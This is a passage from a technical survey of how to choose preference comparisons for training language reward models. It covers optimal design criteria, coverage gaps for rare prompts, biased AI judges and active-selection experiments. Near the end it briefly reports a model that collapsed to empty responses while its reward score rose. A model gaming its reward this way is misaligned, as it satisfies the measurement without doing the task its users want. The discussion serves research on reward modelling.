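A brief literature search found no test that isolates the effect of spreading comparisons on a language reward model, though one may exist. A useful test would select three equal-sized sets of comparisons from the same pool, one at random, one by farthest point and one with density weighting, then train a reward model on each. It would need to report accuracy on rare kinds of prompt separately.

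## Optimal design for choosing comparisons

Space-filling designs require no assumptions about how the reward depends on the embedding. In optimal design, a team starts with a formula for the reward with unknown weights, then chooses the comparisons that determine those weights most precisely. The Danish statistician Kirstine Smith published such designs for polynomials in 1918. If the formula is right, each label also improves predictions for outputs far from the two it compares, so 60,000 labels improve predictions across much more of a 4,096-dimensional space than they would if spread evenly. An optimal design can itself leave a coverage gap if the formula is wrong.

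### How much a comparison reveals

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum over a fixed embedding, with weights w. Let δ be the difference between the embeddings of two outputs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first output wins with probability p = σ(wᵀδ). If y is 1 when it wins and 0 when it loses, the log-likelihood of one label is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The information matrix follows in three steps:

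1. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to w is (y − p)δ.
2. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)δδᵀ. The label y has dropped out, so the curvature is the same whichever output wins.
3. Changing the sign and adding up all the comparisons gives the information matrix:

M = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) δᵢδᵢᵀ

Here δδᵀ is the outer product of δ with itself, the matrix whose (j, k) entry is δⱼδₖ. With enough data, the covariance matrix of the fitted weights is approximately M⁻¹, so a reward difference along δ has variance δᵀM⁻¹δ. This is the kriging variance of a linear reward head without the prior.

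Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) conclude in *Reviving The Classics* from the two factors that a good comparison pairs outputs with very different embeddings but similar rewards. These aims can conflict, because outputs with very different embeddings often have very different rewards too. If the reward model has a single weight, the information a comparison gives about that weight is proportional to z²p(1 − p), where z is the reward difference. This peaks at z = 2.4, where labellers choose the better output 92% of the time, so the most informative comparison is not always a close one.

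### What each criterion protects

To compare designs, a team has to reduce the matrix to one number. The standard criteria have letters for names:

| Criterion | What the team optimises | What this protects |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | The determinant of M, as large as possible | All the weights jointly, by shrinking the volume of their confidence region |
| A-optimality | The average variance of the weights, as small as possible | Each weight separately |
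| G-optimality | The largest variance among a set of reward differences, as small as possible | The worst-covered difference in the set |
| I-optimality | The average variance of reward differences in use, as small as possible | Typical use |

G-optimality is the one that targets the worst-covered region. A fifth criterion, E-optimality, maximises the smallest eigenvalue of M. For a linear reward, Pukdee and colleagues' λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a similar matrix that also reflects how outputs vary in use. Unlike D- and G-optimality, A-optimality has the drawback that rescaling one entry of the embedding changes its answer.

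The earlier example of rare prompts shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 99 common kinds of prompt each make up 1% of use, and 1,000 rare kinds each make up 1 in 100,000. Every kind has its own weight in the reward, the two answers in each pair differ by 1 in the matching entry, and the odds are near even. A team has 60,000 labels:

| Plan | Labels per common kind | Labels per rare kind | Standard error, common | Standard error, rare |
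|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 600 | 0.6 on average | 0.08 | 2.0 with one label, unlimited with none |
| I-optimal | 459 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| D-, A- or G-optimal | 55 | 55 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The I-optimal plan allocates labels in proportion to the square root of each kind's share of use. Random sampling leaves about 549 rare kinds without a label, while the I-optimal plan covers all 1,000 and barely affects the common ones. The G-optimal plan roughly halves the I-optimal plan's standard error for the rare kinds but nearly triples it for the prompts that make up 99% of use. Both plans require the team to recognise the rare kinds and find prompts of each.

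### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

In this example, the D-optimal and G-optimal plans coincide. *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1960) proved that they always do if the G-criterion covers the same candidates that the team can choose from and the team can divide its labels in any proportions.

Let ξ be a design, meaning the share of labels that each candidate difference δ receives. Near even odds, every comparison has the same factor p(1 − p) = 1/4, so only the embedding differences matter:

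M(ξ) = Σ ξ(δ) δδᵀ and d(δ) = δᵀM(ξ)⁻¹δ

With k weights, the theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

- The design maximises the determinant of M(ξ).
- The design minimises the largest value of d over all candidates.
- The largest value of d is exactly k.

The proof starts from the average of d over the design, which is the trace of M⁻¹M, or k. The largest value of d therefore can't be below k. Moving a small share of the labels to a candidate δ changes the logarithm of the determinant at the rate d(δ) − k. If the determinant is as large as possible, no such move can increase it, so no candidate has a d above k.

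With n comparisons near even odds, the variance of a reward difference is 4d/n. The best possible worst-case standard error is therefore

√(4k / n)

For 4,096 features and 60,000 comparisons, this is √(16,384 / 60,000), or about 0.52 in reward units. In the simplest pool, where each candidate differs in only one entry, the optimal design gives each entry about 15 comparisons.

If the true difference is 0.5, a standard error of 0.52 puts the two outputs in the wrong order about 17% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 1.6 million comparisons. No choice of 60,000 comparisons can bring it below 0.52, because no comparison has a factor above 1/4. A prior or a penalty on large weights can bring the standard error below this limit, but only by pulling the weights towards zero. The limit is also lower if the outputs vary in fewer directions, falling to 0.08 with 100 directions.

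A random sample can give far less accurate estimates in directions along which few comparisons differ. If one comparison in 10,000 differs along some direction, about six of the 60,000 will, and the standard error in that direction is 0.82. If the rate is one in 60,000, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no such comparison, which would leave that part of the reward undetermined.

The theorem's guarantee applies only to candidates in the pool, and it applies equally to all of them. The optimal design can't cover Welsh dosing answers if the pool contains none. Any garbled outputs in the pool that point in unusual directions get the same guarantee as the Welsh answers would.

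### Choosing pairs before knowing the reward

The information matrix depends on p, which depends on the reward the team is trying to learn. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when two outputs have equal rewards, but only 0.018, about a fourteenth as much, when their rewards differ by 4.

A sequential design deals with this in rounds. The team labels a first batch, fits the reward, uses the fitted probabilities to choose the next batch, and repeats. This works well where the early fit is roughly right, but the fit is least reliable in a coverage gap. Suppose a gap contains two equally good answers and the early model predicts that their rewards differ by 4. The estimated information from comparing them is then 14 times too low, so the team may never choose that comparison, which would correct the mistake.

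A Bayesian design averages over many plausible rewards instead of relying on one fit. If reward differences of 0 and 4 are equally plausible for a pair, the expected factor is 0.13, so the pair can still be chosen. Shen and colleagues also describe a "Bayesian" D-optimality, but it only adds a prior to the information matrix so that the determinant isn't zero. It still relies on a single set of fitted probabilities.

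A worst-case design ignores p and assumes a limit on the rewards. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the weight vector and every embedding have length at most 1. Two rewards can then differ by at most 2, so the factor p(1 − p) is at least 0.1 for every comparison. Treating all pairs as equally informative therefore gives a worst-case variance at most 2.4 times the theoretical minimum, which raises the standard error from 0.52 to at most 0.81. But if rewards can differ by 5, the variance could be up to 38 times the minimum.

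### How an optimal design can create a gap

Suppose x measures how specific an answer about a drug dose is. At −1, the answer only refers the user to a pharmacist. At 1, it gives the full dosing table with every condition. A team assumes that the reward is r = wx and that, in every comparison, the odds of preferring one answer over the other are near even.

Comparing answers at a and b gives information (a − b)²/4 about w. This is 1 if the answers are at opposite ends of the range, and 1/6 on average if the team picks both at random from it. The optimal design therefore compares only answers at −1 and 1, and the team would need six times as many labels to match it with random pairs. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem confirms that the design is optimal, since d is (a − b)²/4, which never exceeds 1, the number of weights.

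Now suppose both ends have a true reward of 0 but the middle has −1, because an answer there gives a single number without mentioning who shouldn't take it. Labellers split evenly between the two ends, so the fitted w is about 0 and the model gives every answer the same reward. After 10,000 comparisons, the formula gives a standard error of 0.01 for the difference between the middle and either end, but the predicted difference is wrong by 1. Held-out comparisons from the same design would not reveal the dip, because they also contain only the two ends.

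A space-filling design would reveal it almost immediately. Farthest-point selection that started with the two ends would pick the middle next. In one dimension, spreading points out is clearly safer and takes few extra comparisons. But in 4,096 dimensions, no practical number of points comes close to filling the space, while fitting a linear formula takes only enough comparisons to determine 4,096 weights.

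### Guarding against a wrong formula

A hybrid design combines the two approaches by reserving some labels for outputs that the optimal design would skip. Suppose a team with 1,000 labels uses 950 to compare the two ends and 50 to compare the middle with an end. The linear model predicts an even split on those 50, but labellers choose the end about 73% of the time, a difference of more than three standard errors. The standard error of w rises by about 2%. More generally, if a team diverts a share α of its labels from an optimal design, the variance under the assumed formula rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α). Reserving 10% therefore raises standard errors by about 5% at most, which seems a small loss of precision for a chance to find out that the formula is wrong.

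Another option is to add a term in x² so that the model can fit a curve. Comparing −1, 0 and 1 with one another equally often is then close to D-optimal, and the fitted curve would match the dip. However, these comparisons provide half as much information about the slope as comparing only the ends, and they would miss a narrow dip at 0.6 because none of them involves an answer there. With 4,096 features, adding every square and product would also create about 8.4 million extra weights, far more than 60,000 comparisons can determine.

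A third option keeps the linear trend but adds a Gaussian process for local departures from it. If those departures have a standard deviation of 1 and a length scale of 0.5, unlimited comparisons between the two ends still leave a standard error of 1.1 for the difference between the middle and an end. The team would then see that the middle needs labels. Like kriging, this approach depends on the length scale and needs many points when there are many dimensions.

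For a language reward model, the hybrid is probably the most practical of the three. The team could use the reserved labels on named categories or on well-spread outputs, and check in each category whether labellers agree with the model as often as it predicts.

### Guarantees for a fixed pool

Scheid and colleagues turn the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem into a procedure for preference data. A team first collects all its prompts and several answers to each, then runs the Frank–Wolfe algorithm:

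1. Start with some division of the labels among the candidate pairs, and compute d for every pair.
2. Find the pair with the largest d.
3. Move some of the labels to that pair, choosing the amount that increases the determinant most.
4. Repeat until the largest d is close to the number of weights, which by the theorem means that the design is nearly optimal.

The team then sends all the chosen pairs to labellers at once, since waiting for each answer before choosing the next pair is usually impractical.

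Their guarantee limits how much reward a system loses on the worst prompt in the pool when it returns the answer that the fitted model ranks highest. This measures coverage gaps better than average accuracy does, because one neglected prompt is enough to make the loss large. With d features and T comparisons, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to d/√T, and they prove that no method can beat this rate, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor.

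The constants are too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice. It requires at least d² comparisons for d features, or 16.8 million for 4,096 features. Even then, the upper bound on the loss is about 93, although the paper's assumptions already limit the loss to 2. The bound drops below 2 only at around 70 billion comparisons. The paper includes no experiments, so it supports the rate of improvement but not any particular saving in labels.

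They also prove that the procedure needs the whole pool in advance. Suppose prompts arrive one at a time, and the answers to every prompt except the last differ only along one direction, while the answers to the last differ along another. Only one comparison can provide information about the second direction, so the expected loss stays above a fixed amount, however many prompts come before it. A rule for choosing pairs therefore can't fill a coverage gap if the pool contains almost no pairs that cover it.

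### Testing D-optimality with simulated labellers

Shen and colleagues applied D-optimality to the last layer of a small reward network, which took fixed embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Llama 3 8B as input. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and selected 125 to 1,000 pairs. They then labeled the pairs with an existing reward model and retrained the network.

Searching for the best subset of pairs would take too long, so they use an approximation that amounts to scoring each pair separately:

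score = p(1 − p) × δᵀM⁻¹δ

They compute M as if labellers had already compared every pair in the pool, then choose the pairs with the highest scores. A pair scores 1 if no other pair varies in its direction, whereas 100 near-identical pairs score about 0.01 each. The rule therefore favours directions that are rare in the pool, which should help with coverage gaps but could also select garbled outputs. A "past-aware" version adds the earlier comparisons to M, which lowers the scores of pairs in directions that already have labels.

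They compared eight selection rules on a helpfulness dataset and a harmlessness dataset. The two D-optimal rules ranked test responses more accurately than the others and varied less between runs. They also did better with small batches and frequent retraining. Allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts helped most of the rules, which fits the idea that links between groups are valuable.

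These results are encouraging for D-optimality in general, but they provide little evidence about gaps. The reported accuracy is an average over all test prompts, so the gain could have come entirely from common ones. The labels also came from another reward model instead of people. And the method can't find a gap that doesn't show up in the embedding.

### When the labeller is a biased model

If a language model labels the comparisons, this judge may have preferences that people don't share. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, add a second set of weights to describe the judge's bias. Comparisons then have to determine the human reward and the bias together, and the information left for the human reward is

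A − CD⁻¹Cᵀ

A is the information about the reward if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much the two overlap. Suppose the judge favours long answers, and in most compared pairs the more accurate answer is also the longer one. If accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.9 across the pairs, only 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the information about the reward remains. A thousand labels then give about as precise an estimate of the human reward as 190 labels from a judge with a known bias. Adding pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate would restore much of the lost information.

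Their design minimises the average remaining variance, giving more weight to errors that would change what the trained language model writes. They tested it on 49,635 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with 17 judges and 15 combinations of human and judge labels. Regret here measures how far the trained model's output probabilities move from those under a reference reward, which the researchers fitted to separate human data:

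| How the researchers chose pairs | Regret (× 10⁻³) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Closest to even odds | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Average variance, ignoring bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Average variance, allowing for bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Allowing for bias reduced regret by 29% compared with ignoring it, and by 19% compared with D-optimality. Agreement with people was only 0.05 percentage points higher than with random selection. The reference reward was linear in the same kind of features as the fitted one, with only two features per judge, so low regret shows that the design recovered this simple reward efficiently, but not that the reward was right. The weighting is also an average over prompts, so errors on rare prompts count for little.

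The method needs earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels to learn what the bias looks like. In a simulation with 960 judge labels, the adjusted design did worse than the unadjusted one when this earlier sample was small, about as well when it was also around 960, and better when it was twice that size. For a new topic or language, where such comparisons are scarce, a simpler design may be better.

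### Concentrating on near-ties

D- and G-optimality reduce uncertainty about a reward difference even when its sign is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels if the goal is to rank outputs. Suppose the confidence interval for one difference runs from 1 to 5 and the interval for another runs from −0.5 to 0.7. The first is wider, but only the second leaves the order in doubt. Their simpler method always labels the pair with the largest value of

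half the width of the interval − |estimated difference|

The paper's method can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal one. Suppose 100 pairs each depend on a different weight, and the true difference is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. A G-optimal method needs a number of labels proportional to 100/0.1², or 10,000. The paper's method needs a number proportional to 100 + 1/0.1², or 200, ignoring logarithmic factors.

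A second, more complicated method provably ranks every pair correctly with high probability. It starts with a G-optimal batch, then repeatedly removes the pairs whose order is clear and designs the next batch for the rest. The proof assumes a linear reward over known features and no exact ties. It also requires the team to label the entire selection again at the end, because the confidence intervals are not valid for labels that influenced which pairs were chosen next.

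In tests on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with fixed Gemma 2 embeddings, the simpler method predicted held-out labels more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well early on but improved slowly after that. Zhao and Jun say this is because it doesn't use the labels, but the version they describe uses them to estimate p. It more likely slowed because it kept choosing pairs whose order was already clear. When the fitted models chose the best of eight responses, the simpler method's advantage over D-optimal selection was smaller, and some of the confidence intervals for its gains included zero.

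Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the rewards, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences. With an optimisation pressure of 1, overestimating a difference by 2 makes the better output 7.4 times too likely relative to the other. A team that plans to train against the reward therefore has reason to keep narrowing wide intervals after the order is clear.

Zhao and Jun's simulation with 100 pairs also shows that considering only closeness can leave many directions with few labels. Sixty pairs had large reward differences and varied in many directions. The other 40 were close calls and, apart from their small reward differences, varied along a single direction. Always labelling the pair nearest to even odds put most of the labels on those 40. After 20,000 labels, this rule had established the order of far fewer pairs than random selection had. The same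 rule also did worse than collecting no new labels in Du and colleagues' test.

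## Filling gaps in practice and what experiments show

A selection rule can only choose among comparisons a team can collect. To fill a coverage gap, the team also needs prompts from the neglected region, outputs worth comparing and people who can judge them. Most experiments on active selection take the prompts as given and test only how to choose the responses, and their results conflict.

### One collection round

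A round of collection aimed at gaps could go like this:

1. Divide real use into regions, by named category or by clusters in an embedding. Estimate each region's share of use from a random sample of prompts, and its uncertainty with a gap detector.
2. Rank the regions by how much another label would reduce the expected harm from errors.
3. Find or write prompts in the highest-ranked regions and generate several outputs for each, including some from the current language model.
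4. Set aside a random part of this material for an audit.
5. Choose pairs from the rest and send them to people who know the subject.
6. Retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons together, then measure its accuracy on the audit comparisons.

The ranking has to account for both use and uncertainty, because otherwise labels would go to regions that hardly anyone uses or to regions that already have plenty. Suppose each region has one unknown reward difference, whose variance is 4/n after n comparisons near even odds. One more label reduces that variance by 4/(n(n + 1)), and multiplying this reduction by the region's share of use gives the value of the label. That value is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ for a region with 1% of use and 600 labels. For a region with 1 in 100,000 prompts and six labels, it is 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, about nine times as much. If mistakes in the rare region also do ten times as much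 harm, the ratio is about 86.

### Finding realistic rare cases

Stored prompts from real users are the best source for filling gaps, if the team is allowed to use them. But a million stored prompts contain only about ten from a region that makes up 0.001% of use, so someone has to write more prompts for regions that rare.

A language model can write thousands of Welsh dosing questions, but they may read like tidy translations from English. Real users might mix the two languages, misspell the drug or forget to mention the patient's weight. Labeling the tidy questions would then leave much of the gap unfilled. A team could check for this by showing Welsh speakers 100 pairs, each with one real and one generated question, and asking which is real. If they are right 65 times, they have done three standard errors better than guessing, and the generated questions need to be more realistic.

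Filtering can take rare cases back out of the data. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, describe a pipeline that keeps a prompt only if an existing reward model scores GPT-4's answer well above their own model's. GPT-4 then rates the responses from 1 to 5, and the pipeline discards pairs with equal or extremely different ratings. These two filters remove about 10% of the prompts and nearly 60% of the pairs. After human review, about 20% of the original material remains.

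This saves a lot of labelling, but both filters depend on models that may have gaps of their own. If GPT-4 overlooks a misplaced decimal point and gives both answers a 5, no person sees the pair. A team looking for gaps should send labellers a random share of what the filters discard. Hu and colleagues found that reward models trained on the 30,000 human-reviewed pairs were about one percentage point more accurate than those trained on the 54,000 pairs from the previous stage. That difference is an average over four benchmarks, so it doesn't show how accuracy changed on rare topics.

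*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) instead uses the reward model to find altered responses that it scores inconsistently with their quality. It then corrects such variants for the most influential 5% of training pairs and trains the model on the corrected variants. The reward model became more robust to altered responses and did as well as before on ordinary test data. But every variant starts from a labeled pair, so the method can repair weak spots near existing data but not on topics that have no data.

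### Finding competent labellers

Judging outputs on a rare topic often takes expertise that few labellers have. If labellers pick the better output with probability q, the number of labels needed to establish which output is better is proportional to q(1 − q)/(q − ½)². One label from a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time is therefore as informative as about 43 labels from people who are right 60% of the time. This assumes the non-experts make independent mistakes. If most of them prefer whichever answer sounds more confident, and that answer is the worse one, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to choose it.

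A short test can screen out people who are guessing. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20 comparisons with known answers, a guesser passes about 2% of the time and someone who is right 90% of the time passes about 99% of the time. If nobody knows both pharmacy and Welsh, the team could have a pharmacist judge the doses in translation and a Welsh speaker judge whether the original is clear and whether the translation preserved the dose.

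AI judges are cheaper, but their accuracy also varies by region. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested their judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, on RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to pick the best of four responses. The judge scored 93% on safety but only 37% on following precise instructions. Before filling a gap with labels from such a judge, a team needs to know how accurate the judge is there.

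### When synthetic comparisons add information

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, make new comparisons without writing any text or asking for any labels. Their method, LENS, works on embeddings:

1. Compute the embeddings of both responses in each of 1,000 labelled comparisons.
2. Train a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses each embedding to 16 numbers and reconstructs it from them. An extra term in its loss pushes preferred and rejected responses apart.
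3. Add a little random noise to the 16 numbers and convert the result back into an embedding.
4. Give the new pairs the same labels as the originals, so that altered versions of a preferred response still count as better than altered versions of a rejected one.

Each reward model chose the best of 16 responses, and a separate reward model scored its choice. With eight times as much data, the average score rose from 1.43 to 2.20 on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and from 0.78 to 1.48 on summaries. Adding noise to the embeddings without the autoencoder gave only 1.46 on the first task. With four times as much data, a noise variance of 0.01 gave a score of 1.96, compared with 1.63 for a variance of 0.001 and 1.51 for a variance of 1.

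The extra pairs add no new judgements to the original 1,000, only the assumption that a small move in the compressed space does not change which response is better. Where this assumption is true, it can stop the reward model from fitting chance patterns in a small sample, and the improvement in scores is real. Tao and colleagues prove that the reward difference is preserved if the noise and the reconstruction error are small enough relative to it, so the guarantee is weakest for pairs with similar rewards. The assumption is false for an error such as a misplaced decimal point, which the synthetic pairs would teach the reward model to ignore. The experiments measured average scores, not accuracy by region.

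Synthetic pairs can also hide a gap. Six labels near even odds give a standard error of 0.82. If a team expands them to 48 and counts each as independent, the formula gives 0.29, although the extra labels add no information about what people prefer. A gap detector should therefore use only the original comparisons.

A synthetic comparison adds information when its label comes from a new source. For example, if a pharmacist has approved an answer, a program can multiply the dose by ten to create a version the team knows is worse. It can do the same in Welsh for every drug with a published dose range. These comparisons would teach the reward model only about wrong doses, so people would still need to judge whether the answers are clear or leave out a warning.

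### Why the audit needs its own labels

A random test set of 10,000 comparisons contains about ten from a region that accounts for 0.1% of use. If the reward model is right 80% of the time in that region, ten comparisons give an estimate of its accuracy there with a standard error of 13 percentage points. A hundred comparisons targeted at the region reduce the standard error to 4 points. Random sampling would need about 100,000 comparisons to include a hundred from the region.

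If a round of collection raises accuracy in the region from 60% to 80%, overall accuracy rises by only 0.02 points, but the improvement is more than three standard errors when measured on 100 comparisons targeted at the region. To detect a smaller rise, from 75% to 80%, at two standard errors, a team would need about 550 comparisons, or somewhat fewer if it tests both reward models on the same ones.

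The audit comparisons have to be a random sample from the region. Pairs selected for uncertainty are usually harder than average, and pairs selected for a large predicted difference are usually easier, so accuracy on either would be misleading for the region as a whole. Generated prompts have a similar problem, so the audit should use real ones wherever there are enough.

Once a team uses audit results to decide what to collect next, the reward model starts to fit the audit set, so later audits need at least some fresh comparisons. If a team audits 20 regions where nothing has changed, it should also expect about one to appear to have changed by two standard errors or more, by chance.

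### Choosing responses from 30 models

Melikidze and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of active selection. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families each wrote a response. An ensemble of 20 reward heads on a fixed embedding estimated each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule chose two responses for an AI judge to compare. The researchers updated the ensemble after every 64 prompts. They then trained a separate reward model on the finished dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2.

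The table shows how much four of the rules raised the score above the starting value of 0.290, on four sets of prompts:

| How the pipeline chose the pair | UltraFeedback | Skywork | Both combined | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.278 | +0.223 | +0.269 | +0.360 |
| Most uncertain pair | +0.297 | +0.244 | +0.300 | +0.306 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.262 | +0.292 | +0.383 |
| Always the same two models | +0.100 | +0.129 | +0.153 | +0.085 |

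DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other, calculated from the upper end of the first response's reward interval and the lower end of the second's. It therefore favours pairs with large predicted differences in reward. Hu and colleagues' pipeline instead discards the most lopsided pairs as too easy. The earlier calculation gives some support to DeltaUCB, since it found that a comparison can be most informative when one response has a 92% chance of winning. A judge also makes fewer mistakes when one response is clearly worse.

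On the UltraFeedback prompts, choosing the most uncertain pair beat random selection by only 0.019, just short of the study's 0.02 threshold for significance. On the Tulu 3 prompts, it did worse than random selection by 0.054. The method mostly selected responses from small, older models, because their quality was erratic and hard to predict. Labels on those responses reduce uncertainty, but a stronger language model will rarely write anything similar, and ranking by uncertainty alone doesn't account for that.

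DeltaUCB beat random selection on all four sets of prompts, by 0.023 to 0.061. But when the researchers repeated the UltraFeedback run with five random seeds, DeltaUCB's average gain was 0.282, with a standard deviation of 0.011. That average is nearly the same as random selection's result from a single run. DeltaUCB's original gain of 0.339 is five standard deviations higher, so the two figures may come from different settings. The researchers also tried 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and chose the best by its score on RewardBench 2 itself, while random selection had no such settings. If all 12 were equally good, picking the highest score would add about 0.018 by luck. DeltaUCB is probably better than random selection, but perhaps not by much.

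Always comparing the same two models, Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion and with 32 billion parameters, gave by far the least accurate reward models in the table. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, which fits the idea that styles neither model uses never get a label. However, this method also uses no judge and assumes that the larger model's response is always better, so wrong labels may explain some of the loss. The same data still worked very well for training a language model directly with DPO, with an average gain of 0.137 on four other benchmarks, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Data that produce a good language model on common tasks can therefore produce a poor reward model.

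Every prompt received one comparison whichever rule the researchers used. The rules could fill gaps in the kinds of response that had labels, but not in the topics that the prompts covered. The researchers leave how to select prompts to future work.

### What sampling from the current model adds

The simplest way to update the pool is to have the current language model write the outputs, which researchers call on-policy sampling. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain why this can help even without a selection rule. The first batch of labels gives a rough idea of what people prefer. The updated model then writes outputs closer to the ideal model's, so the next batch contains more of the differences that matter for it, and the next update is more accurate.

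Their coverage number C is the largest ratio, over all directions in the embedding, between how much the ideal model's outputs vary and how much the sampled outputs vary. Leaving out constants and other factors, the number of comparisons needed to bring the error down to ε is at least, in the worst case,

C / ε² with outputs from the starting model only

and about

the larger of R² / ε² and C × ln(R / ε) with outputs from the current model

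where R limits how far apart the weights of the starting and ideal models can be. With C = 1,000, R = 2 and ε = 0.1, these are 100,000 and 3,000. Halving the error raises them to 400,000 and about 3,700. Sampling from the current model does not avoid the cost of poor coverage at the start, since the first batch must still grow with C. But the team pays that cost a few times instead of 1/ε² times.

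In their chat experiment, DPO with on-policy sampling reached a length-adjusted win rate of 45.4% after three rounds, compared with 41.3% for DPO on a fixed set of outputs and 32.0% for the starting model. But the on-policy run used newly labelled outputs in every round, while the other run trained on the same labelled outputs three times. After one round, the on-policy model's win rate was 39.8%. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having more labels.

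Coverage has a narrower meaning in this theory than in the wider problem. The theory assumes a linear model and a fixed distribution of prompts, and C measures how well the samples cover what the ideal model would write for those prompts. On-policy sampling can shift labelling towards responses that training has made common, including ones that the reward model overrates, but it doesn't make rare prompts, such as a dosing question in Welsh, any more common.

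Kim and colleagues also propose taking half of each batch from a G-optimal design. This removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. But the guarantee applies only when ε is at most about 1/d for d features. Ignoring constants, the method needs dR²/ε² comparisons, which is then at least d³R², or about 69 billion for 4,096 features and R = 1. They did not test this design.

### Active selection against random selection

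A rule for selecting which responses to compare has less to add if the current model already produces useful ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with online DPO, in which a language model writes responses, a judge compares some of them, and training updates the model before it writes more. One version chose pairs of responses at random. The other first chose the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The experiments used four language models with up to 7 billion parameters and judges ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

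Active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate. On harmlessness prompts with GPT-5-mini as the judge, it was lower for all three models tested:

| Language model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Each cycle took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time is a serious drawback when an AI judge answers in seconds, but it would matter much less if a pharmacist spent ten minutes on each comparison.

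Active selection did seem to protect one model, Gemma 2B, from collapse. With random pairs on the harmlessness task, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while with active selection it hardly changed. These are averages of three runs that varied widely. The 9.6-point drop has a standard deviation of 15.9, which is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and two losing almost nothing. If each run had a one-in-three chance of collapsing, all three runs with active selection would avoid collapse about 30% of the time, so the difference could be luck. Llama 3.2 3B showed a similar difference with the weakest judge, which makes luck less likely.

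In one of the collapses, Gemma 2B was training against the Beaver reward model from Dai and colleagues' project. Its average response length fell from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate according to Beaver rose from 50% to over 70%. Empty responses were probably rare in Beaver's training data, so the reward error may come from a coverage gap, but Oh and colleagues did not check this.

They also point out that they tried only one selection rule, which was not based on diversity. DPO trains the language model directly, so the experiment never fitted a reward model whose gaps could shrink.

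### Ten times fewer choices

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices simulated by a larger reward model that had learned from people. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched the win rate of ordinary offline training on 200,000.

They compared four methods, and each differs from the one before in more than one respect:

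| Method | Who writes the responses | How it chooses the two to compare | When the models update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | At random | Once, after all the choices |
| Periodic | The latest retrained model | At random | After every 25,600 choices |
| Online | The current model | At random from 16 responses | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | The current model | The pair out of 16 on which 100 reward heads disagree most | After every 64 choices |

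The tenfold saving is the difference between the first row and the last, so it combines the effects of exploration (deliberately choosing uncertain pairs), on-policy sampling, much more frequent updates and a change to the training signal. The usual signal for a response is its predicted chance of beating the other one, minus one half. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal, which they call an affirmative nudge. With a nudge of 0.01, signals of 0.20 and −0.20 for the two responses become 0.21 and −0.19.

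The last two rows both include the nudge and the frequent updates, so the difference between them is the effect of exploration. Information-directed training did better, but the paper shows this only as two curves on a graph, without a figure for the number of labels saved. The last method also replaces the linear reward head with a small neural network, which could account for some of the difference, although the researchers say that this change alone did not help the other methods.

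An example from Asghari and colleagues shows why choosing pairs could help. The model was asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, and its 16 responses included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Comparing those two would teach the reward model almost nothing, and random selection wastes some labels on such pairs. The reward heads disagreed most about a pair in which one response called the comment positive and the other neutral. Asghari and colleagues also describe an earlier study that found uncertainty-guided selection can improve the reward model significantly. Because that study kept the language model fixed, it is better evidence for the effect of exploration alone.

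The paper also predicts a thousandfold saving, with a million choices matching a billion. Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured, this is a guess about how two fitted curves continue. The paper extends the curve for the new method to five times the number of training prompts, and the curve for offline training to 5,000 times that number.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things:

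| Study | What the method chose from | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | Responses from 30 models | Random pairs from the same models | Modest gain in reward model accuracy, depending on the rule |
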